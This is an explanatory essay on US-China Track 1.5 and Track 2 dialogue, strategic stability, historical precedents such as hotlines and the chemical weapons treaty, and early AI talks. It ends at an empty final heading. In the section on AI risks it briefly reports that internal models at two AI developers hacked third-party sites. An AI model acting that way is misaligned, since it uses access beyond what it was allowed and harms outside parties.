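# Track 1.5 dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and the place of private AI developers in strategic stability talks

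## What Track 1.5 dialogue and strategic stability mean

Track 1.5 dialogue is diplomacy in which serving officials, usually attending in a private capacity, meet people from outside government, such as scholars, retired officers and company staff. American and Chinese specialists used it from 2004 to 2019 to discuss nuclear weapons, on which their governments held no sustained official talks. Track 1.5 talks have since come to cover artificial intelligence (AI) too. Their usual aim is strategic stability, a condition in which neither rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons.

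Both ideas are now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and the United States and China opened official talks on their risks in 2024 and again in 2026.

### The three tracks

The numbering dates to 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville distinguished unofficial "Track Two" diplomacy from official "Track One" diplomacy. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, define the tracks in similar ways.

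| | Who attends | Whom they speak for | Usual record | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Diplomats, ministers, heads of state | Their governments | Official statements, sometimes an agreed text | Commitments by states |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials together with outsiders | Formally, themselves | A summary, with no quoting by name | Proposals and drafts that bind no government |
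| Track 2 | Scholars, retired officials, company staff | Themselves | A summary, with no quoting by name | Proposals and drafts that bind no government |

An official who attends privately can go beyond the government's talking points and try out an idea without committing anyone to it. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, describe how this worked in the 2004–2019 nuclear dialogue, which both men attended. The organisers opened each round by saying that participants spoke for themselves and that nobody should quote them by name. Yet a Pentagon agency paid for almost all of the dialogue, and the organisers consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand on timing, substance and the American message. No participant thought they could say whatever they liked, and their private status served more to let governments disavow their remarks than to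 make them independent.

Although the talks were off the record, the organisers wrote up the rounds and published some of the reports. Their account of the February 2015 round, Pacific Forum's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, gives the attendance (some 80 experts, officials, officers and observers) and the topics covered.

Such a meeting can produce a draft agreement or a joint statement, but someone then has to take it to people with the power to decide. USIP calls the ways of doing this "transfer" mechanisms, such as a confidential briefing or a memo. Transfer worked for the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 talks and ended as Track 1. The US-China nuclear dialogue never moved to Track 1. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) thinks it is impossible to say whether the talks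 brought official dialogue any closer.

Writers disagree about what counts as Track 1.5. Santoro and Gromoll define it as dialogue that officials attend in a private capacity. NTI applies the label to a nuclear security dialogue that also included industry and international bodies such as INTERPOL. Others extend it to dialogue in which people outside government attend under something close to government instructions.

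Track 1.5 dialogues can differ greatly from the textbook model. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with about 40 participants. Its hosts were the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. As Feng (2026) reported in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, the department's head, Liu Haixing, addressed the meeting, and state media published his remarks, so they were not private. The Chinese participants included government officials, while the Americans came from "strategic and business circles". Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes the same imbalance and lists AI among the areas in which participants called for cooperation.

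Official talks that include outside experts are sometimes also called Track 1.5. In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren proposed a similar arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a standing government mechanism with industry representatives in its subgroups. They rightly do not call it Track 1.5. A meeting is Track 1 if both governments have sent people to speak for them, however many engineers also attend, because it can end in a commitment. Mixed meetings that don't meet this condition are Track 1.5. The Beijing meeting belongs in this category, since neither press account names anyone who spoke for the American government.

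### Strategic stability and the fear of being struck first

The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear strategy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* gives a simple definition: two nuclear-armed states are stable when neither has a reason to strike first, because each is sure the other could still retaliate with devastating effect. Santoro and Gromoll record that American participants in the nuclear dialogue divided the idea into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability holds when leaders in a confrontation judge that using nuclear weapons is not worth the consequences, and arms-race stability holds when neither side takes steps that set off a costly build-up.

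Some invented numbers show how fear alone can undo crisis stability. Suppose that two countries each have enough missiles to destroy 60 of the other's cities. The missiles stand in fixed silos, and whoever fires first destroys two-thirds of the rival's force on the ground. Retaliation then costs the attacker 20 cities instead of 60. Let *p* be the probability, in the minds of one country's leaders, that the rival is about to attack. If they count only their own losses, they compare:

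- strike now: lose 20 cities
- wait: lose 60 × *p* cities on average

Waiting is better as long as *p* is below one-third. At 20 percent, the leaders would lose 12 cities on average by waiting, so they do not strike. Then a false radar warning raises *p* to 40 percent. They would now lose an average of 24 cities by waiting, so striking first looks better, even though they still think an attack is probably not coming. The rival's leaders can do the same calculation, and they know the other side is doing it, which gives them a reason to raise their own *p*.

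If the missiles are instead on trucks and submarines, a first strike destroys only a tenth of them. The side that strikes first then loses 54 cities, so striking first is better than waiting only if *p* is above 90 percent. The same alarm is therefore much less dangerous, which is why strategists care so much about whether a retaliatory force can survive an attack.

Arms-race stability concerns the years before the crisis. If one country builds better sensors or missile defences, the 54 starts to fall back towards 20, and the other country has a reason to build more missiles. The first country may have wanted only to protect itself, but the other cannot see its motives and has to plan for what the equipment can do. This is called the security dilemma. Steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, the other responds, and both can end up worse off.

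The United States and China currently disagree about how American missile defence and China's growing arsenal affect strategic stability. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms-control specialist explains that American missile defence alarms experts in Beijing because an American first strike would leave so few Chinese missiles that a small number of interceptors could stop them. Washington has replied that its homeland defences are defensive and not directed at China. China has made its missiles more mobile and enlarged its arsenal, which the essay presents as restoring the balance. Santoro, writing from the American side, calls the same expansion a crash build-up that has created new problems.

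### Where AI comes in

Speed is the most familiar worry. According to the Brookings essay, many Chinese scholars accept that AI makes armed forces more efficient but fear that it also makes accidental escalation more likely. They want humans to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the example, faster weapons and automated warnings leave leaders less time to discover that their 40 percent was a false alarm.

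Cyber operations can affect both sides of the comparison. An intrusion into the computers that control nuclear forces looks like preparation for an attack, so it raises the victim's *p*. If the intruder could also disable some of the victim's missiles, it would expect less retaliation for striking first. Capable AI hackers would make both the intrusion and the sabotage more plausible.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This risk is less hypothetical than it used to be. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party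 sites. It is still conjecture that such an incident could lead to a nuclear crisis.

Fear of a decisive lead, one so large that the loser can never make up for it, drives an arms race in AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China also summarises, describes something very close to the security dilemma: when the two countries seek safety by getting ahead in technology, both may end up less safe, and only shared limits would prevent this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent illustrated the dilemma in September 2026 when he rejected a pause in AI development, using reasoning that a Chinese official could also apply to the United States: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

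Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Topics for track IIs* that racing may be fiercest when each side overestimates the other, but that it is unclear whether disclosure would correct the overestimates. They cite two formal models with different results. In the earlier one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In the later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, it does so only when a small lead in performance brings a large gain in the chance of winning. Both models give reason to doubt that openness always calms a race, but they rest on strong assumptions, including that a developer behaves like a single rational actor, so neither result is conclusive.

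Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a narrower exchange. One government would share its analysis of how particular systems, especially AI systems, might lead to escalation, and the other would comment on the assumptions or correct them. That could help with the misreadings that raise *p*, without either side having to tell the other how good its best model is.

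### Two meanings in current use

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Foreign Minister Wang Yi's official explanation of the phrase, which has four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and the promise of peace. In arms control, strategic stability concerns nuclear weapons, and only the promise of peace comes close to that meaning.

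The two governments also interpret the phrase differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their statements and found that Wang tied the phrase to China's "core interests", its political system and the joint communiqués that govern the Taiwan question. The White House fact sheet left out Taiwan and focused on trade. Liu notes that in Washington the term often implies reducing risk between rival powers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* goes further, treating the Chinese usage as a demand that each side keep out of the other's affairs.

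Sources disagree about which side came up with the wording. Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, writes that the Americans proposed "strategic stability" and the Chinese added "constructive". Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, describes the wording as a Chinese formulation that the White House echoed.

The broad reading predates the summit. In the early rounds of the nuclear dialogue, Chinese participants took "strategic stability" to concern the whole distribution of power, and wondered whether Americans who asked for it wanted to hold back China's rise. The two sides took four or five years to agree on basic terms. Some Chinese experts also use the narrower meaning. The Brookings essay describes two schools among them, one of which includes technical and military scholars who define strategic stability much as American arms controllers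 do, as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race. The full 2026 phrase is best kept for the political relationship, and "strategic stability" alone for the arms-control condition, because two governments can endorse the relationship without having done anything to bring about the condition.

### Who can keep the promises

Nuclear weapons belong to the governments that negotiate over them. Participants in the unofficial nuclear dialogue needed to hear from the people who operate China's missiles, and after some years officers of the Chinese rocket forces joined and presented papers. For frontier AI, the people with the equivalent knowledge work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI.

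Officials already rely on private AI developers. During the May summit, Bessent said that the American government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Before the talks planned for September, Reuters reported an American proposal to ask AI developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. But China's state broadcaster said that if Washington wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they work on its own companies, according to the Center for American Progress.

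Either way, the difficulty is that a government can promise its rival that developers will test a dangerous model, hold it back or report an accident, but the people who would have to do these things work for companies that did not make the promise. Those employees would also be the first to know if the promise was broken.

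## Before 2019: hotlines, unofficial arms talks and the chemical industry's part in a treaty

People who propose AI talks between Washington and Beijing usually borrow from emergency hotlines between capitals, long-running unofficial meetings, a chemical weapons treaty that private companies helped to shape, and a 2015 promise about hacking. Some of these worked well, but others failed for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons or chemicals and would also apply to AI.

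### Lines between capitals

EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* recounts that the two countries agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after they had struggled to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a teletype machine at each end, rather than a telephone, and a cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government agreed to keep its part of the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

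The line carried an incident warning four years later, during the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin what the aircraft were for, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. The message arrived in writing and Kosygin's staff had a duty to bring it to him, so he did not have to agree to a conversation first.

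In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, for more routine business. Their staff exchange notices in fixed formats, at first mainly about missile launches and later also about the data and inspections that arms treaties required. Advance notice of a test launch gives the other side one less reason to fear an attack. Because the centers exchange notices daily, somebody at each end also knows how to read an unusual one.

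The United States and China began with meetings instead. Under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both sides meet regularly to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft operating near each other. Godek and Elmgren, who model their proposed AI dialogue on it, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But continuing to meet is a modest test of the agreement. Three years after it was signed, the two countries had the kind of accident it was supposed to make less likely, and it gave them no emergency line.

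On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The Americans made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China detained all 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the Chinese foreign ministry as soon as he heard. It was a Sunday morning, and nobody was at the ministry, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), Prueher recalls instead that the ministry was not accepting calls. It summoned him at about nine that evening. By then it had picked a negotiator and prepared its position, which was that the American plane had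 rammed the Chinese one and that Washington owed an apology and reparations. Prueher attributes the delay to Chinese officials wanting a plan before any of them starts talking.

Before the crisis he had met two men close to President Jiang Zemin for tea, and he turned to them when he suspected that the ministry was not passing on his views accurately.

In 2008 the two militaries agreed on a telephone link. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), one government asks the other for a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered when Americans called to test the line or offer holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen". A Pentagon adviser recalled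 that nobody answered when the Americans called in March 2009, after Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. Officials spoke about 24 hours later.

The best-known refusal came in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

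The equipment worked, and staff were often there to answer, but they lacked permission to say anything. According to Fortune, the Chinese system relies on slow consultation among political leaders and does not let generals improvise with a foreign rival. Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want hotlines so that they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences. In 2023 the Americans were calling about something they had just done, which must have strengthened that suspicion. Refusing the call is also a way to show anger. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, accused China of opening and closing channels for this purpose.

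These accounts come mostly from Americans. The pattern also appears in contacts other than phone calls. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, lists several crises after which contacts shrank, including the 1999 NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. He worries that a hotline could also go unused after a politically sensitive AI incident.

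A written notice, like Johnson's in 1967, would deal with part of the problem, because it needs no consent from the recipient and a government that prefers to deliberate can read it first and reply later. But the recipient could still suspect the sender of making excuses. Procedures for the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 have to deal with both the wish to deliberate and the suspicion.

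### What unofficial talks achieved

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the movement they founded. Their meetings were Track 2, and some of their ideas spread well beyond them. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) traces one such idea, a zone in Central Europe free of chemical weapons, which a Pugwash study group discussed in the 1970s. An international commission on disarmament included the proposal in its 1982 report, and in 1985 East Germany's ruling party and West Germany's main opposition party turned it into an outline agreement. The zone was never established, as the West German party was out of government and couldn't commit the state to it.

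The US-China nuclear dialogue had much closer ties to government. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, at a cost to the Pentagon of about $5 million. The retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu, who contributed a chapter, recalls 29 participants at the first Beijing round and more than 80 at later ones. The Chinese group grew to include serving and retired officers, diplomats, weapons scientists and people from the nuclear industry. The American group included serving officials from three departments and former commanders of US nuclear forces.

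Participants also argued early on about terms other than "strategic stability". Santoro and Gromoll report that when an American spoke of strengthening "deterrence", Chinese participants heard something close to blackmail. They estimate that participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to go beyond prepared talking points. Small groups and role-playing exercises helped.

After that the Americans learned things they could hardly have learned elsewhere. In 2008 they found out that Beijing was reviewing its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and they watched Chinese experts argue about it. According to Yao, the American team eventually stopped questioning whether the promise was genuine, although it still doubted the promise would hold in extreme circumstances. The Chinese heard senior Americans acknowledge that the United States was already vulnerable to Chinese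 retaliation, and explain that no president could say so publicly without trouble from Congress and from allies such as Japan.

One disagreement in the talks is directly relevant to exchanges between AI specialists. The Americans argued that small cooperative steps among working-level staff build confidence that spreads up to leaders. The Chinese answered that confidence has to start at the top, and that technical cooperation without it can backfire. Their example was the technical exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, which ran from 1996 to 1998, until a congressional committee alleged that China had been spying on American weapons labs and the programme ended. Engineers from rival AI companies who held similar exchanges could also be accused of spying.

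Washington had always wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed on an official nuclear dialogue in 2006. It produced a single seminar at the Pentagon in 2008, and an American arms sale to Taiwan ended plans for a follow-up. When the Obama administration proposed official talks again, the Chinese experts in the Track 1.5 dialogue seem to have unanimously favoured accepting. Roberts writes that the Party rejected their advice. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

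Beijing then also began using the unofficial talks as an argument against official ones, which Chinese participants called unnecessary because a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue already existed. The Americans replied that the dialogue could not replace official talks and threatened to stop paying for it.

In 2018 the Chinese side did not host its round, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. No officers from the missile forces attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support that year and formally ended the dialogue in March 2020. Roberts adds that by then each meeting was producing fewer new insights. Yao mentions visa problems and says that Chinese participants had been harassed at American airports.

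The withdrawal failed to force official talks. The governments held one brief round on nuclear arms in November 2023, and the talks then stalled, according to The Express Tribune. The unofficial nuclear talks had ended because there were no official ones, and they restarted in Shanghai with that problem unsolved. This makes it hard to defend cutting off an unofficial channel to punish a government for avoiding an official one. Those who lose the channel are often people who were already arguing for official talks.

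### How chemical companies joined a treaty

Nuclear diplomats could do most of their work without private companies, but the Geneva negotiations to ban chemical weapons had to involve industry because ordinary factories handle the ingredients. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that can be turned into mustard agent in a single step. Checking compliance with the ban meant sending foreign inspectors into commercial plants, and the United States alone had about 20,000 of them.

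Part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. By 1978, the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a worldwide ban. The congressional study gives three reasons. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to influence the treaty rather than have a finished one imposed on them. And after the public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam, opposing a ban would have looked terrible. Bernauer dates the industry's serious interest later, to around 1986–87, when a treaty suddenly seemed within reach.

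The best-known event in this history is the Canberra conference of September 1989, which the United States and Australia first proposed as a meeting about trade in chemical weapons ingredients. Many developing countries suspected a plan for export controls that would hold back their own industries, so the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty. Sixty-six states attended, along with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported at the time that companies had previously disagreed about inspections and negotiated privately for months before jointly pledging to help achieve a ban. They also announced a permanent industry forum in Geneva, and the American industry association promised a voluntary programme for reporting suspicious orders to the government.

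AI talks face a similar suspicion. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The Canberra organisers got past the problem by dropping the subject that caused it. The American government would find that harder, because it regards its chip export controls as a security measure.

Governments also tested the draft rules on their own factories. In February 1989 West Germany ran a trial inspection at a plant that made one of the chemicals on the treaty's control lists, and sent its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the negotiating body in Geneva. Such trials can show, before a treaty is signed, what inspectors need to see and which secrets an inspection exposes. The Italian institute IAI drew on several such trials in its study of how to protect confidential information.

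The finished treaty gives companies considerable protection. A plant that handles the middle category of controlled chemicals gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last no more than 96 hours. For the category with the widest commercial use, the notice is 120 hours and the limit is 24 hours. Companies can cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate site-specific agreements on what inspectors may do. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the threat of industrial espionage, since spies had so many other methods. Australia's foreign ministry later reported in *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that every inspection in the country had gone smoothly and that confidential information had stayed protected. This fits the earlier prediction, though the government was assessing its own work.

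At one point the companies wanted more inspection than the governments did. The draft treaty covered plants that made specific dual-use chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. This would have made cheating harder and spread the burden to their competitors. The US government liked the idea until it realised that the rules would cover some of its own sensitive military sites. The negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than the industry had asked.

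Industry does not always support arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The treaty still has no inspectorate. Companies gain influence when they are consulted, and whether they use it to support a treaty depends on what they stand to lose.

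The comparison with AI companies is weakest here. A ban on nerve gas did not stop chemical companies from selling anything they wanted to sell. A limit on frontier models would apply to an AI company's main product, since the same model may help one customer design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Covering up equipment to protect trade secrets would also work less well for AI. An outside tester can question a model without seeing its parameters, but a rival that obtained enough of the answers could train its own model on them to copy some of the abilities, a process called distillation. The military stakes also differ, because no government believed that falling behind in pesticides would make it lose a war.

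The timescales also differ. The chemical negotiations lasted about two decades, and the treaty came into force only in 1997, while AI companies replace their best models within months.

The comparison works better for the chips that train AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) observes that chemical weapons have no legitimate use, but their ingredients and the factories do. Like the ingredients, chips have many harmless uses and are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats the control of chemical ingredients as a useful model, but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. One advantage for AI is that the most capable models come from a handful of companies, whereas the chemical treaty had to reach tens of thousands of plants.

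### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The United States and China have made a much less demanding agreement about business. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, and it included no inspections or neutral body to decide whether either government had broken it.

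Whether China kept the promise is still in dispute. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp drop in intrusions by groups it believed were based in China. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusation.

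Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and blames the wording. An intrusion counts as a violation only if the hackers meant to help a company, and neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The word "knowingly" causes a similar problem, because a government can always say it did not know what a private hacker was doing. It could say the same about an AI developer. A promise to report a certain kind of AI incident within a fixed number of hours would be easier to check, because the other government would not have to prove intent. It would still have to find out that the incident had happened.

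## 2019 to early 2025: unofficial AI talks and the first government meeting

The Pentagon withdrew its support for the unofficial nuclear dialogue in 2019. That October, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held the first round of a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The two governments held no official talks on AI until May 2024, so for four and a half years American and Chinese specialists discussed the subject in unofficial meetings like this one.

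### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion held that January, participants described how the dialogue began and worked. Chris Meserole, who helped to start it while at Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race. The program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which many people had expected to be one of the hardest tasks for a machine. Meserole worried that the two countries would build up military AI in response to each other with very little contact between them. He preferred to start with two countries because he thought that useful norms about nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there.

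Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalled that after a session on AI at a forum in July 2019, Brookings representatives asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether Brookings and Tsinghua could hold a dialogue. The first round took place three months later. The dialogue was funded by two private charities, the Berggruen Institute and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. Unlike the nuclear talks, it did not depend on Pentagon money.

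Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, led the American delegation in the years before 2025. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and had completed 11 rounds by January 2025. They had completed 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

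The participants published nothing for the first few years. Meserole said that this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations at the early meetings built personal relationships that helped when the pandemic forced the talks online.

Before the early rounds, each team also wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most valuable ones were about failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. His reasoning resembled the security dilemma. If American planners believe that China's armed forces do not understand how AI fails, they will expect China to deploy it early and without safeguards, and they will be tempted to skip safeguards themselves. Chinese planners can make the same assumption about the Americans. A memo in which the other side's experts describe the failures correctly removes that reason to hurry, although a rival can still understand a danger and decide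 to accept it.

Vocabulary caused trouble, as it had in the nuclear dialogue, so the teams began a glossary. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, these included lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. The teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write common ones. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said it tried to map how each country's technology and security culture shaped its understanding of "meaningful human control". The work also gave the teams something to do when more substantive talks had become difficult.

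The glossary came out in August 2024. Its comparison of definitions is not binding, but it can help negotiators notice when wording acceptable to both sides means different things in English and Chinese.

The teams also worked through hypothetical crises, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She started with short cases meant to keep people from reciting prepared positions. Later, Americans and Chinese played war games on mixed teams. The cases included an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-generated disinformation, and the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident and which had caused it. The two sides took turns proposing cases, and she found that their choices showed which dangers each feared most.

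Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part in the games, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone insisted on keeping humans in charge. The games' design encouraged that result. Schneider acknowledged that games can also focus mainly on competition, and that this dialogue used them to look for dangers the countries share. Players' agreement about accidents that neither side wants may not extend to weapons that one side strongly wants.

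By the spring of 2024, the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate. They had also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The dialogue also had fairly clear limits. During the 2025 discussion a journalist asked how the two armed forces differed in their use of AI, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Americans therefore had to work out much of China's policy from conversation.

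The teams also had different expectations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across cognitive tasks. Lu did not believe that current methods would lead to it. Xiao said that Chinese experts argued fiercely about the question, and that some strongly believed AGI was coming. Several Chinese participants in early 2025 thought it was far away, which gave them less reason to bargain over it then. Xiao also said that each new set of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

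In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant who had worked in government, said that such talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that they save busy officials some of the work of coming up with ideas. He did not think a Track 2 dialogue could ever claim more access than official diplomats have.

### An accident that nobody would believe

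Another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time the two governments held their first meeting on AI. Two of the Americans described this series of talks to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who asked for anonymity.

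The anonymous official said that the Chinese preferred to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans used role-playing to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" hits the other country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon insists that the algorithm failed and that nobody meant to attack. The players soon saw that no government would believe this if relations were as tense as those between the United States and China. A country could make the explanation credible only by working on safety standards and openness long before the accident.

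The group therefore moved on to practical rules. By about 2020, when Shanahan joined, it was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote their terms down, partly because what the Americans called a "system" the Chinese might call a "platform". The group then turned to how armed forces should test AI weapons and investigate accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so the Americans wanted standards for how each country investigates its own accidents. Under these standards, a country would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem. They hoped to finish the standards in Thailand, and planned to take up generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

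According to the anonymous official, a Chinese participant once suggested a safety level of 75 percent. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he asked in reply what the loss would be, "One dead American?" He may have been joking, but he had described someone who understands a failure rate and is willing to accept it, and Meserole's memos are of little use with such a person.

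These experts met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans but did not mind, because a Chinese intelligence report would get their arguments to Beijing quickly.

### AI companies at the table, 2023

Both of these dialogues were mostly about weapons, which armed forces buy and control. Talks about the most advanced general-purpose models needed people from the companies that make them. The first known talks of this kind took place in Geneva in July and October 2023 and became public when the *Financial Times* reported them in January 2024. The details come from that report, which relied mostly on anonymous sources, and from other outlets' summaries of it.

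Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions that the newspaper did not name, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, an organisation that mediates in conflict regions, convened the meeting, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

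The Italian headline is misleading, because no major Chinese AI company took part, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Google DeepMind did not take part either, although DailyAI reported that DeepMind received a briefing.

One participant said the organisers had told White House, British and Chinese officials about the meetings in advance. But no account mentions a serving official taking part, so the meetings count as Track 2.

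Participants discussed AI's risks, called for more investment in safety research, and looked for a scientific way to build more capable systems safely. One source argued that international standards on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would be impossible unless "this group of actors" agreed on them. That may be true of the American companies, but the Chinese developers that would have to follow the standards did not attend. A Tsinghua professor can explain what Beijing is likely to accept, and perhaps persuade some officials, but cannot say what Baidu will do with its next model.

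The company staff knew what their own laboratories could do, but they could not make promises for the United States, and anything technical they said could help a competitor. Guest and Williams, among others, later studied which topics would be safe to discuss. Press accounts of the 2023 meetings mention no agreed text, so the talks mainly showed that experts from rival countries and several leading developers were willing to meet.

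### From Woodside to Geneva

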